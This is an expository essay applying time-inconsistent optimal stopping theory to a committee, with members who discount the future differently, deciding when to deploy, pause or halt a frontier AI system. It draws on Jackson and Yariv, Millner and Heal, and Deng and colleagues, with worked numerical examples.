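# Stopping decisions by a committee whose members discount the future differently: whether to deploy or halt a frontier AI system

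## The decision to deploy, pause or halt, and how discount rates enter it

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide when to deploy a system and when to pause or halt work on it. Often a group decides, such as a board, a safety committee or a panel of officials. Its members can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about when to deploy or halt it, because they value benefits and harms that lie years ahead differently. This difference is usually measured by the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person lowers the value of a benefit or harm because it comes later. More patient members have lower discount rates.

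Economists and mathematicians treat the choice of when to act as a stopping problem. The decision-maker watches a state that changes over time and at each moment either takes a final step or keeps waiting. An investor deciding when to build a factory faces such a problem, as does a company with a finished model and a growing set of test results.

### Deploying, pausing and halting

California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Deploying the model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside tester does not count as deployment, and neither does running it within the company. Large developers must publish how they review their risk assessments before deploying a model or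 using it extensively internally.

Pausing means stopping some of the work with the intention of deciding later. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of safety evaluations should stop certain research and development, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. A pause can be short. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was putting off training its next model by at least six weeks; *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The effect of a pause depends on how the developer uses its staff and computers in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares a pause in which all computing power serves customers with one in which the power freed from building stronger models goes to safety research.

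Halting means ending the project for good. Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, study a government choosing when to end its investment in a research project while its citizens discount the future at different rates. The project is described by a measure that moves randomly, and the lower this measure falls, the more the government gains from ending the project.

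In a stopping problem, deployment and halting are final steps and a pause is a period of waiting, which is a considerable simplification. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the launch of a very powerful system as a single event while granting that the real process may be gradual. Deployment is also only partly final. A company can withdraw a service from its customers, but once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies.

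Waiting also has drawbacks. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. A pause in development prevents the second danger while it lasts, but the first keeps building up from models already in use. Bostrom also counts the benefits lost by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if a safe and very capable system had arrived sooner.

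### The discount rate

Most economic models use exponential discounting, in which a person lowers the value of a benefit by the same proportion for each year of delay. A benefit B due in t years has a present value of B × e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. For example, 100 units of benefit due in 30 years are worth about 74 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about 9 at 8%. A person with the lower rate would therefore give up about eight times as much now to secure the same benefit.

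Economists disagree across much of that range. Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which the economist Martin Weitzman asked many economists what rate they would apply to long-term projects such as limiting climate change. The answers averaged 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. The 100 units are worth about 74 at a rate one standard deviation below the average, and about 13 at a rate one standard deviation above it.

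If a person's discount rate is a basic ethical judgement, a committee cannot expect its members to agree on one by studying the problem harder. *Discounting under Disagreement* (Heal and Millner, 2013) takes this view, holding that others may reject a person's rate but cannot call it incorrect, any more than they could a taste for whisky over wine. Economists have still argued about the right rate, and did so at length after the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on climate change, because much of its policy advice depended on the rate chosen.

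### A stopping problem for one person

Suppose one person controls the release of a model. Releasing it brings an immediate benefit of 100 if it is safe and an immediate harm of 100 if it is dangerous. She thinks the chance that it is dangerous is q. She can release it today or spend a year on a test that will show for certain whether it is dangerous. After the test, she can release a safe model or scrap a dangerous one for a payoff of zero.

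Releasing today is worth 100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q. Testing first is worth e^(−r) × 100(1 − q), because the test delays the benefit by a year and prevents the harm.

If no test is available, she should release the model whenever q is below 50%. At q = 20%, immediate release is worth 60, but testing for a year first is worth about 74 to someone who discounts at 8% and about 79 to someone who discounts at 1%. The gain over immediate release is the value of waiting, and it comes entirely from her freedom to scrap the model if the test result is bad.

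If q is small enough, the year's delay costs more than the test saves. The two options are worth the same when

q = (1 − e^(−r)) / (2 − e^(−r)).

The threshold is the value of the state, here the believed risk, at which the best choice switches from waiting to stopping. It is about 7.1% for the person who discounts at 8% and about 1.0% for the person who discounts at 1%. If both believe the risk is 5%, the impatient one releases the model and the patient one runs the test, even though they agree about the model, the test and the stakes.

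A stopping rule extends this comparison to every state and date, and prescribes stopping when that is worth at least as much as the best way of continuing. Economists developed the theory for business investment. Robert Pindyck describes an irreversible investment as using up an option, since the firm can no longer wait for news before deciding. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modelled a project whose benefits and cost both fluctuate randomly, and found that for reasonable parameter values a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project, which is the business counterpart of a halt.

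In Bostrom's version of the release problem, the system goes through a series of tests, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each one. The decision-maker initially considers seven values for the chance of catastrophe, between 1% and 99%, to be equally likely. Safety work lowers the true chance over time, and a new test takes place each time it has fallen by another fifth. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. In most of the cases Bostrom computed, the expected delay is short but greater than zero.

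These examples favour waiting in one respect, because the tests work without deployment. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where information arrives over time, from learning by doing, where it comes from using a technology on a larger scale. Laboratory tests will not reveal a side effect that appears only among millions of users, however long the company waits. A plain stopping problem leaves out learning by doing, so it can overstate how much a pause would teach.

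### Why one person keeps to a plan

A plan is time-consistent if, without new information, the decision-maker will still want to follow it when they reconsider it later. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that this requires discounting all future dates at one constant rate.

His example is a person in 1956 who divides spending between 1957 and 1958. At a constant discount rate r, a benefit in 1958 carries e^(−r) times the weight of one in 1957, whether the person is choosing in 1956 or in 1957, so in 1957 the person still prefers the original plan. The same reasoning applies to stopping problems. After s years, the present value of every remaining payoff has grown by the same factor, e^(rs), so the ranking of the options does not change.

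Other patterns of discounting lack this property. A person might give a weight of 1 to a benefit now, 0.7 to a benefit in one year and 0.6 to a benefit in two years. Offered 100 in one year or 125 in two, this person compares 70 with 75 and plans to wait for the 125. A year later, with the same weights and the same sums on offer, the person compares 100 now with 125 × 0.7, or 87.5, and takes the 100.

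Reversals in this sense come from discount weights that depend on how far away a date is and do not fall at a constant rate. Changing course after a failed safety test is not a reversal, because a stopping rule already specifies what to do after each result. Giving extra weight to a particular calendar date does not cause reversals either. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday, which may deserve extra weight in every year's plans.

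A constant discount rate prevents only the reversals that discounting causes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator discounts at a constant rate but can still regret a policy, for instance because a firm that knows the regulator is free to change its mind acts to influence the next rule. A group is also not necessarily consistent over time, even if each member discounts at a constant rate and is therefore consistent individually.

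### Discounting, beliefs about risk, and caution

Members who want different dates may be equally patient but hold different beliefs about risk, and the two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. Suppose one member discounts at 1% a year but believes that a future benefit faces a steady hazard of 7% a year, meaning roughly a 7% chance each year of losing it for good. The chance that the benefit survives t years is e^(−0.07t). Multiplying this by the discount factor e^(−0.01t) gives e^(−0.08t), the same factor used by a member who discounts at 8% and sees no risk. Both value 100 units in 30 years at about 9. Evidence that the hazard is really 2% could change the first member's mind but not the second's. Bostrom therefore models the risk of death separately and keeps the discount rate for pure time preference, which is caring less about something simply because it comes later.

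Beliefs about what waiting will achieve matter as much as discount rates. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that puts all its computing power into safety research needs at least 17.2 months to bring the danger of its final model under a monthly ceiling. If the research were half as productive, this would take about 34 months. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of risk, so two members with identical discount rates could easily disagree by a year or more about how long a pause should last.

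Caution, unlike discounting, concerns how heavily a person counts a bad outcome against a good one, regardless of when they occur. Bostrom describes a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails. Few people would accept, although the gamble leaves their expected lifespan unchanged. In the release problem above, suppose the person who discounts at 8% is so cautious that she counts the harm of 100 as if it were 1,000. Her threshold drops from 7.1% to about 0.8%, which is stricter than the 1.0% of the patient person who weighs gains and losses equally.

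Impatience can favour either a later or an earlier launch, so an impatient committee member is not necessarily reckless. When the main benefit of success is a much longer life, Bostrom finds that a higher discount rate moves the best launch date later, because the extra centuries of life lose most of their value while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight. When success would also make life much better, a higher rate can move the date earlier.

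Deng and colleagues isolate the effect of discounting by giving all members the same beliefs about the state and the same payoff from stopping, so that only their discount rates differ.

### Two ways to weight the members

Economists often turn several valuations into one decision by imagining a planner, a single decision-maker who combines them with a formula. Deng and colleagues' formula can favour some members over others in two places.

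One is the weights, written as the distribution F, which set the share that each discount rate receives. The other is the attitude function φ, an increasing function that the planner applies to each member's valuation before taking the weighted sum. For two members with valuations V₁ and V₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the planner maximises

w₁ φ(V₁) + w₂ φ(V₂).

If φ(x) = x, this is a plain weighted average.

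The patient member values the 100 units due in 30 years at 74 today, and the impatient member values them at 9. With equal weights and a plain average, the planner values them at about 42 and would turn down an offer of 38 today. If φ is the square root and the weights stay equal, the planner values the units at about 34 and takes the 38. The patient member's high valuation has less influence because square roots compress large numbers more than small ones. If the patient member's weight then rises to 80%, the planner turns down the 38 again.

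Deng and colleagues therefore read φ as the planner's attitude towards the members' discount rates. The more sharply φ bends in this way, the more the planner favours the impatient members, and in the extreme case only the highest discount rate counts. A chair who wanted to favour one side of a committee could apparently do so by adjusting either F or φ.

That example involves a single choice made today. A committee deciding when to deploy or halt an AI system has to choose again at every later date, with the same members and the same disagreement. Can it find a stopping rule that it will still want to follow at those dates? If so, does the rule depend on whose discount rate carries the most weight, and does it matter whether that weight comes from F or from φ?

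## Why a group of consistent members makes inconsistent plans

Suppose a committee of two oversees an AI system that will be ready in a year. Deploying it then would bring a benefit of 10, and a further year of safety work would raise the benefit to 14. The committee values each option at the plain average of its members' valuations. The patient member multiplies a benefit by 0.9 for every year of delay, and the impatient member by 0.5. These multipliers, called discount factors, correspond to discount rates of about 10.5% and 69% a year. The rates are further apart than one would usually find, but they keep the arithmetic short.

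Today the committee values deployment in year 1 at 10 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 7.0, and deployment in year 2 at 14 × (0.81 + 0.25)/2, or 7.42, so it plans to do the extra year of work. Once year 1 arrives, deploying at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 14 × 0.7, or 9.8, so the committee deploys. It reverses its plan even though nobody has learned anything new and the patient member still prefers to wait, while the impatient member still prefers to deploy in year 1.

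The reversal happens because the impatient member discounts future gains and losses more heavily than the patient member does. In year 1, the patient member would gain 2.6 by waiting (12.6 against 10) and the impatient member would lose 3 (7 against 10), so the loss is larger. A year earlier, the patient member counts that gain as 0.9 × 2.6, or 2.34, while the impatient member counts the loss as only 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so the gain is larger.

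The committee reverses its plan only when the later benefit lies in a certain range. A year ahead, it plans to wait for any benefit above 13.21, but in year 1 it waits only for one above 14.29. When the members' discount rates are less extreme, the range can be very narrow. If they discount at 1% and 8% a year, a plan made one year ahead reverses only when the later benefit lies between 10.44 and 10.45. For a plan made thirty years ahead, the range runs from 10.18 to 10.45. At ordinary discount rates, then, a committee planning a one-year pause will rarely reverse itself for this reason. The effect becomes important when the plan covers decades or when one member has a very high discount rate.

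### How constant rates average to a falling one

The further away a benefit is, the more of the committee's average valuation comes from the patient member. The figures for the example are below.

| Years until the benefit | Average discount factor | Committee's discount rate over the following year | Patient member's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 35.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 27.8% | 64% |
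| 2 | 0.53 | 21.6% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 12.8% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 10.7% | 99.7% |

The same thing happens with any number of members. If their discount rates are r₁, r₂, … and their weights are w₁, w₂, …, the committee multiplies a benefit t years away by

h(t) = w₁e^(−r₁t) + w₂e^(−r₂t) + …

The committee's discount rate at distance t is −h′(t)/h(t), the proportional rate at which its discount factor h falls. This is an average of the members' rates, with member i weighted in proportion to wᵢe^(−rᵢt). At t = 0 these are the original weights, and as t grows they shift towards the member with the lowest rate. Differentiating again shows that the committee's rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the members' rates under the shifted weights. This variance is positive whenever members with positive weight have different rates, so the committee's rate then falls as t grows and approaches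 the lowest of those rates.

Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *Weighted discounting*, study functions of this kind under the name weighted discount functions. Written with the distribution F of the members' rates, the formula is

h(t) = ∫ e^(−rt) dF(r).

Most discount functions that economists use have this form. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (2018) quotes a 1928 theorem by the mathematician Bernstein, which implies that a discount function is a weighted one exactly when it is continuous and its successive derivatives alternate in sign. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a benefit falls like 1/(1 + kt), meets both conditions. Psychologists and economists often use it to describe individuals who break their own plans. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) derive it from a population of consistent people whose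 discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight on a benefit t years away is then 1/(1 + t).

As Wei (2016) points out in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, the formula also describes one person who is unsure which constant discount rate to use. Weitzman showed in 1998 that, under this kind of uncertainty, the rate for the distant future tends to the lowest of the possible rates. Heal and Millner found the same limit for a group that lives off a shared resource and divides the proceeds among its members.

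Weitzman later assumed that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. With the mean and spread of his survey, this gives a group discount rate of

3.96% / (1 + 0.0218t).

The discount rate falls to about 2.4% after 30 years and 1.2% after a century, so a committee of economists with these views would discount a benefit less than a third as much for a year's delay a century from now as for a year's delay today.

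The limit depends on each member having a constant rate. In *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) showed that when members discount hyperbolically, each with a different k, the group's long-run k is the weighted harmonic mean of theirs. The impatient therefore keep some influence however far ahead the group looks. With equal weights on k = 0.02 and k = 0.10, the group's k settles at about 0.033. Averaging still worsens the inconsistency, though. They also proved that if the members can be ranked by how quickly their impatience declines, the group's impatience declines faster than the lowest-ranked member's.

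Disagreement also makes a group more patient. Two members who both discounted at 39.9%, the average of the two rates in the example, would multiply a benefit two years away by 0.45, while the divided committee multiplies it by 0.53. Wei proved more generally that a group whose rates are more dispersed, in a precise statistical sense, discounts less heavily at every future date. Ebert and colleagues found that more diverse groups invest later in an investment problem.

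### The theorem of Jackson and Yariv

A committee that dislikes these reversals might replace the plain average with a formula that gives more weight to whoever stands to lose most, or one that penalises inequality between the members. Jackson and Yariv proved that, under conditions that look mild, no such formula prevents the reversals.

They consider a group that chooses a stream of benefits, one for each date, which all members share. Each member discounts at a constant rate and values the benefit at each date with a smooth, increasing utility function. The group ranks streams by a formula of its own, which is also smooth (twice continuously differentiable) and has two further properties:

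- **Unanimity.** If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- **Time consistency**, in the sense of Jackson and Yariv. If the group prefers one stream to another, it still does after both move back a date and the same benefit goes in front of them. Dates on which the two streams agree have no effect on the ranking.

By the theorem, the group's discount factor must then equal that of one particular member. If no two members share a discount factor, the group's ranking is that member's ranking, whatever the others prefer. This dictator can be a different person in a different group. The journal version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), stresses that any difference in time preferences is enough to cause the conflict.

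The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. A smooth formula that is consistent in this sense must discount at a single constant rate, just as a consistent individual does. To show that the rate must be one of the members' own, Jackson and Yariv suppose that it is not and look for a trade across three dates that every member would accept and the group would refuse.

Suppose the two-member committee tries to be consistent by always using the average discount factor, 0.7. Someone offers it 4.7 units now and 10 units in two years, in exchange for 14 units next year. The patient member values the trade at 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1, a gain of 0.2. The impatient member values it at 4.7 − 7 + 2.5, also a gain of 0.2. At a factor of 0.7 the trade is worth 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9, a loss of 0.2, so the committee turns down an offer that both its members want. The impatient member likes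 the trade for the payment now, and the patient member likes it for the payment in two years. Someone in between values those two payments less, relative to the 14 units given up, than either member does.

A trade of this kind exists for any group. If the group's discount factor is d, the trade is to receive d² − k units now, give up 2d next year and receive 1 the year after. A member with discount factor δ values this at (δ − d)² − k. If k is positive but small enough, the value is positive for every member whose factor differs from d, while the group values the trade at −k. Small versions of the trade work even when utility is not proportional to the benefit. The rest of the proof uses similar trades over more dates to show that the group's utility function must also match the dictator's.

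Letting the group's discount rate vary over time doesn't help much either, if everything else stays simple. Suppose the members share one utility function, and the group multiplies it at each date by a discount weight, with any pattern of weights allowed. Jackson and Yariv showed that, under fairly general conditions on utility, unanimity then requires the group's weights to be an average of the members' own. The group therefore either has a dictator or is present-biased, meaning it is less patient about near benefits than about distant ones.

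A related theorem by Stéphane Zuber is more restrictive. As Alcalá (2016) summarises it in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, a group can respect unanimity and rank streams by a rule that ignores their starting date only if all its members have the same discount rate. Even a dictatorship does not meet both conditions when the rates differ, because Zuber lets each person receive a separate stream of benefits, and a dictator who ignored someone else's stream would pass up improvements to it that would harm nobody. A deployment date is the same for everybody, so Jackson and Yariv's setting is closer to this case.

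Their theorem has an exception that is directly relevant to stopping problems. If each option is a single benefit on a known date, the committee can use the average of its members' discount factors without ever overruling a unanimous preference. In the opening example, it would value 14 a year later at 9.8, so it would prefer the 10 however far away both dates were. Its choices would be consistent, and neither member would be a dictator.

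The exception disappears once the deployment date depends on news, as it does in nearly every interesting stopping problem. Suppose the committee can either deploy in a year for a benefit of 14 or follow the result of a test due today, which the system has an even chance of passing. If it passes, the committee deploys at once for a benefit of 9.4. If it fails, the company rebuilds the system over two years and deploys it for a benefit of 20. In expectation, following the test yields 4.7 now and 10 in two years, the same two payments as in the trade above. Both members prefer following the test to deploying in a year, but a committee that uses the factor 0.7 prefers to deploy in a year.

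Changing the attitude function φ does not remove the inconsistency either. Deng and colleagues use a weighted sum of φ of each member's valuation. This rule respects unanimity because φ is increasing, and it normally responds to more than one member. If φ is a square root and the weights are equal, the committee in the opening example still narrowly plans to wait (2.619 against 2.618) but then deploys in year 1 (3.16 against 3.10).

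### Keeping to the first date's valuation

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but argue that Jackson and Yariv's condition asks for more than time consistency. They separate three properties of a group's preferences:

- **Stationarity** concerns a single date. If the group prefers one plan to another today, it also prefers it today when both plans start a year later.
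- **Time invariance** compares dates. The group ranks options by how far away they are, and does so in the same way whenever it meets.
- **Time consistency** also compares dates. The group ranks two plans for particular calendar dates the same way next year as it does today.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that gives weight to members with different discount rates cannot have stationary preferences, because its average discount rate falls for outcomes further in the future. It can therefore be time-invariant or time-consistent, but not both. The committee in the example was time-invariant, because it weighted its members 50/50 both today and in year 1.

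To be time-consistent instead, the committee has to change the weights as time passes. Millner and Heal proved that only one pattern works. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor δᵢ, the weight after t years must be

wᵢδᵢᵗ / (w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + …).

After one year the weights in the example are 0.9/1.4 and 0.5/1.4, or about 64% and 36%. The committee's discount factor for the next year rises from 0.7 to 0.757. Waiting for the 14 is now worth 10.6, which is more than 10, so the committee carries out its plan.

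These weights are the patient member's shares in the table above. Using them is equivalent to keeping the weights at 50/50 and always valuing benefits as the members did on the first day. The committee then has no reason to revise a plan unless it gets new information, because it never evaluates the options from a later date.

The drawback is that control passes to the patient member. The impatient member has 24% of the weight after two years, 5% after five and 0.3% after ten. Millner and Heal are right that this is not a dictatorship, since the impatient member's preferences still shape the early part of the plan. But for a decision that comes up ten years later, the result would be almost the same as under a dictatorship.

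### What people do when they choose for a group

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, had people act as planners for others. In six sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 participants each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The computer matched participants in pairs and paid each one according to the other's choice, so nobody chose their own payment. Participants earned an average of $39, plus $5 for attending.

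The experimenters assigned each group member a discount factor and showed the planner what each option was worth to that member after discounting, so no participant had to wait for money. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. In the first choice, the planner could give these two the value of 105 units now, which paid them 105 each, or of 160 units a period later, which paid them 32 and 144. The third member received 80 either way. The second choice delayed both options by a period, which changed the payments to 21 and 95, or 6 and 130.

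More than a third of the participants took the early option in the first of these choices and the late option when both were postponed. Over three such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was consistent throughout. The rest were biased in the opposite direction or showed no clear pattern. Jackson and Yariv estimate that random choices would produce this much present bias with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸. Just under a third of participants chose as if they were only maximising the total, while the others also disliked unequal payments.

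The experiment is good evidence that people add up others' interests in roughly the way the theory assumes. Anyone who maximises the total has to switch in the pair above, because 210 is more than 176 and then 136 is more than 116. The experiment is weaker evidence that groups abandon their plans. Millner and Heal object that planners made each choice only once, from a single point in time, so the experiment tested only stationarity. A test of time consistency would let the planner choose a plan, pay out its first part, and then let the planner choose again for the remainder.

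They find some support for changing weights in a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, also from 2014. The spending data clearly do not fit a model with fixed weights and one common discount rate, but they fit much better if the weights on household members shift over time as the formula above requires. Households may therefore keep to joint plans more often than the laboratory result suggests, although their members usually know each other well and stay together for years.

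### Why a later committee might refuse the weights

Whether a committee should accept shifting weights depends on what its members have already received. Millner and Heal imagine twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner splits it equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would still treat their claims as equal and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, and Millner and Heal conclude that a fixed group should be time-consistent.

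Millner and Heal's other case is a country that discovers a large oil deposit. Each generation of citizens decides how much to extract, and some citizens care more about the distant future than others. Millner and Heal expect time invariance here, because each generation will weigh its own members' opinions, and the people who made the original plan will no longer be there to defend it.

A committee that oversees an AI system can resemble the second case even over a few years, since members may leave and their successors never agreed to the first plan. A new impatient member could reasonably ask why their opinion counts for 36% just because the committee first met a year ago. The starting date is also hard to justify. The twins can use the date of their inheritance, but a committee overseeing an AI system could use the start of training, the first safety review or its own founding, and each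 would produce different weights today.

Even if the members stay the same, the argument from the twins is weaker before deployment. Ada has a smaller claim at 70 because she has already enjoyed her money, but the impatient committee member has received nothing by year 1, and their weight still drops from 50% to 36%.

Alcalá's model shows what could make the bargain acceptable. Its members own capital jointly and can divide each year's consumption as they like. An efficient division gives the impatient more early and the patient more later, and the members' weights then change exactly as in Millner and Heal's formula. The impatient lose influence in return for early consumption. A committee choosing a deployment date has nothing to divide in this way, so it would need to compensate its impatient members differently, such as with an early concession on another decision.

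Heal and Millner describe another way to hold a group to its first plan, one that does not require anyone to accept new weights. If the plan was efficient when the group adopted it, any later change makes at least one member worse off, so requiring unanimous consent for changes will preserve it. In year 1, the patient member would veto immediate deployment because it is worth 10 to them, while the benefit from waiting is worth 12.6.

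Without such a rule, a committee that foresees its own reversal has fewer options than it seems to have. Today it would like to deploy in year 2, which it values at 7.42, but it knows the year-1 committee will deploy at once, so the only plan it can count on is the one worth 7.0. Strotz advised a person in this position to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Deng and colleagues apply this advice to groups by looking for equilibrium stopping rules, which no later version of the planner gains by departing from.

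## The smooth aggregation rule and the stopping rules it can keep to

A committee that weights its members the same way at every meeting will sometimes want to abandon its plans, but it may still find a stopping rule it will follow. Deng and colleagues look for such rules in a paper that first appeared in 2023 and was later published in *Mathematics of Operations Research*. Their planner may use any increasing attitude function φ, so the plain average is one case among many.

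### What the planner maximises

The planner chooses the stopping rule that makes

∫ φ( E[ e^(−rτ) g(X_τ) ] ) dF(r)

as large as possible. From the inside outwards, the symbols mean the following:

- X is the state of the project, a number that moves randomly over time, and τ is the date on which the rule stops. This date depends on how the project goes, so nobody knows it in advance.
- g(X_τ) is the payoff from stopping in the state that the project has reached by then.
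- E[ e^(−rτ) g(X_τ) ] is the expected discounted payoff, given the present state. It is the value of the rule to a member with discount rate r.
- The integral applies φ and the weights F to these valuations. For two members it is the sum w₁φ(V₁) + w₂φ(V₂) from the opening section.

If φ(x) = x, the planner can average the discount factors first, and the objective becomes E[h(τ)g(X_τ)], where h is the weighted discount function that Ebert and colleagues studied. If φ is curved, the planner can't do this, because φ applies to each member's expected payoff separately. No single discount function then describes the committee, so the planner has to keep track of every member's valuation.

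Deng and colleagues model the state X as a one-dimensional diffusion, a process without jumps that obeys dX = μ(X)dt + σ(X)dW, where μ is the average drift, σ is the size of the random fluctuations and W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. In their halting model, stopping yields K − x when the state x is below K, and nothing otherwise. One can think of x as the estimated value of finishing the project, and of K as the value of the staff and computers that a halt would free.

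As an example, let K be 100, and let two members with equal weights discount at 1% and 8% a year. The state drifts upwards by 5% a year and has a volatility of about 24.5%. With these numbers, a payoff that arrives when the state first falls from x to a has an expected discount factor of a/x for the patient member and (a/x)² for the impatient one. Both factors allow for the chance that the state never falls that far. Suppose the state is 100 and the committee will halt the project when the state falls to 60, for a payoff of 40. This rule is worth 24 to the patient member and 14.4 to the impatient one, and the plain average is 19.2.

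### Where φ comes from and whom it favours

The form of the objective comes from the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005). In it, a person does not know which of several probability models is correct. The person works out the expected utility of an action under each model, applies φ to each result, and averages the results, weighting each by how plausible its model seems. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as its argument grows, the person dislikes actions whose expected utility varies greatly from model to model. Deng and colleagues replace the models with discount rates.

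The replacement changes what φ means. In the original formula, a concave φ expressed caution about being wrong, since only one probability model can be correct. Committee members each have their own discount rate, so a concave φ now expresses a view about how to treat people who disagree. Deng and colleagues also allow the formula to describe one person who is unsure which rate to use, in which case φ keeps its original meaning.

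Raising member i's valuation by one unit raises the planner's total by wᵢφ′(Vᵢ). If φ is concave, φ′ is larger at lower valuations, so the planner gains most by helping whoever values the rule least. With positive payoffs, that member is always the most impatient one, since e^(−rτ) shrinks as r rises. At the opening section's valuations of 74 and 9, an extra unit for the impatient member counts about 2.9 times as much as one for the patient member under a square root, and about 8.2 times as much under a logarithm.

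The usual measure of this bias is −φ″/φ′. (Deng and colleagues' preprint has φ rather than φ′ in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) With negative payoffs, a concave φ favours the patient member instead, because the impatient member discounts a distant harm most heavily and so assigns it the highest value.

The bias also vanishes when the planner stops immediately. An immediate payoff g(x) is worth the same to every member, so φ′ is the same for all of them. This strongly affects where the threshold lies.

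### A game between the present planner and later ones

Strotz advised planners to choose only among plans they will follow. Deng and colleagues turn this advice into a game in which the planner in each state is a separate player who controls only whether to stop at that moment.

They describe a stopping rule by its stopping region R, the set of states in which the planner stops. The rule depends on the state alone and ignores the calendar. A planner in state x, who expects everyone else to follow R, gets φ(g(x)) by stopping. By waiting, the planner gets

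J(x, R) = ∫ φ( E[ e^(−rτ) g(X_τ) ] ) dF(r),

where τ is now the first date after the present on which the state enters R. R is an equilibrium if, in every state outside it, waiting is worth at least as much as stopping.

Inside R, the rule prescribes stopping, so a planner could depart from it only by waiting. The definition of equilibrium above places no condition on this departure, because stopping and waiting always tie there. A diffusion immediately moves both above and below its starting level, so a planner who starts inside R and waits is back in R after zero time. J(x, R) therefore equals φ(g(x)) throughout R.

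### Adding states until nothing changes

To find equilibria, Deng and colleagues take any stopping region and add every state in which stopping now beats waiting for that region. They repeat this with the enlarged region until there is nothing left to add. In symbols, one round replaces R with

Θ(R) = R ∪ { x : φ(g(x)) > J(x, R) }.

Suppose the committee in the example averages its members' valuations and starts with the rule the patient member would choose alone, which is to halt at 50. The table compares the options in four states.

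| State | Stop now | Wait for 50 | Wait for 68.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 38.2 | already in the region |
| 65 | 35 | 34.0 | already in the region |
| 75 | 25 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 21.6 | 21.2 |

In every state between 50 and about 68.3, a planner would rather stop than wait for the state to reach 50, so the first round raises the threshold to about 68.3. In the second round, waiting is better in every state above the new threshold, so the process ends.

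The committee started out following its patient member but arrived at a rule that halts earlier than even its impatient member, who alone would halt at 66.7. Planners between 50 and 68.3 stop because they either doubt that a plan to wait until 50 will be kept or don't like it enough to wait, and stopping is their only alternative. With a square-root φ, the same starting rule leads to a threshold of about 68.9.

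Every region this process converges to is an equilibrium, even if it takes infinitely many rounds. Call the successive regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and let R* be their union. If a state x is not in R*, no round added it, so J(x, Rₙ) was at least φ(g(x)) in every round. As the regions grow, the date the state enters Rₙ converges to the date it enters R*. Because g and φ are continuous, J(x, Rₙ) converges to J(x, R*), which must then also be at least φ(g(x)). A planner at x is therefore willing to wait, and another round would add nothing to R*.

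Conversely, if R is an equilibrium, a round leaves it unchanged, so the process that starts at R also ends there. The limits of the process are therefore exactly the equilibria. This half of the theorem does little to help find an equilibrium, since it requires starting the process at one.

Huang and Nguyen-Huu devised the method for one person with a falling discount rate in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2017). They treat each round as a further level of strategic reasoning, so a person who starts with naive plans ends at an equilibrium that depends on those plans. Two committees with the same members, weights and project could therefore settle on different thresholds if their first plans differed.

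### Too many equilibria

Stopping in every state is always an equilibrium, because a planner gains nothing by waiting if all later planners will stop immediately. In the halting model, this rule gives the same payoffs as a threshold of K, where the payoff has dropped to zero.

The halting model also has a continuous range of equilibria between these extremes. Deng and colleagues show that, under conditions set out below, halting at a threshold a is an equilibrium exactly when a is at least a fixed number a*. In the example, a* is 60, so thresholds of 60, 68.3, 80 and 95 are all equilibria.

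Some of these rules are worse for every member than an alternative. At a state of 80, a committee with a threshold of 80 halts and each member gets 20. If it could rely on its successors to wait for 60, waiting would be worth 30 to the patient member and 22.5 to the impatient one. From a state of 100, a threshold of 80 is worth 16 to the patient member and 12.8 to the impatient one, while a threshold of 60 is worth 24 and 14.4. Their unanimous preference for 60 has no effect, because no single planner can change what the others do.

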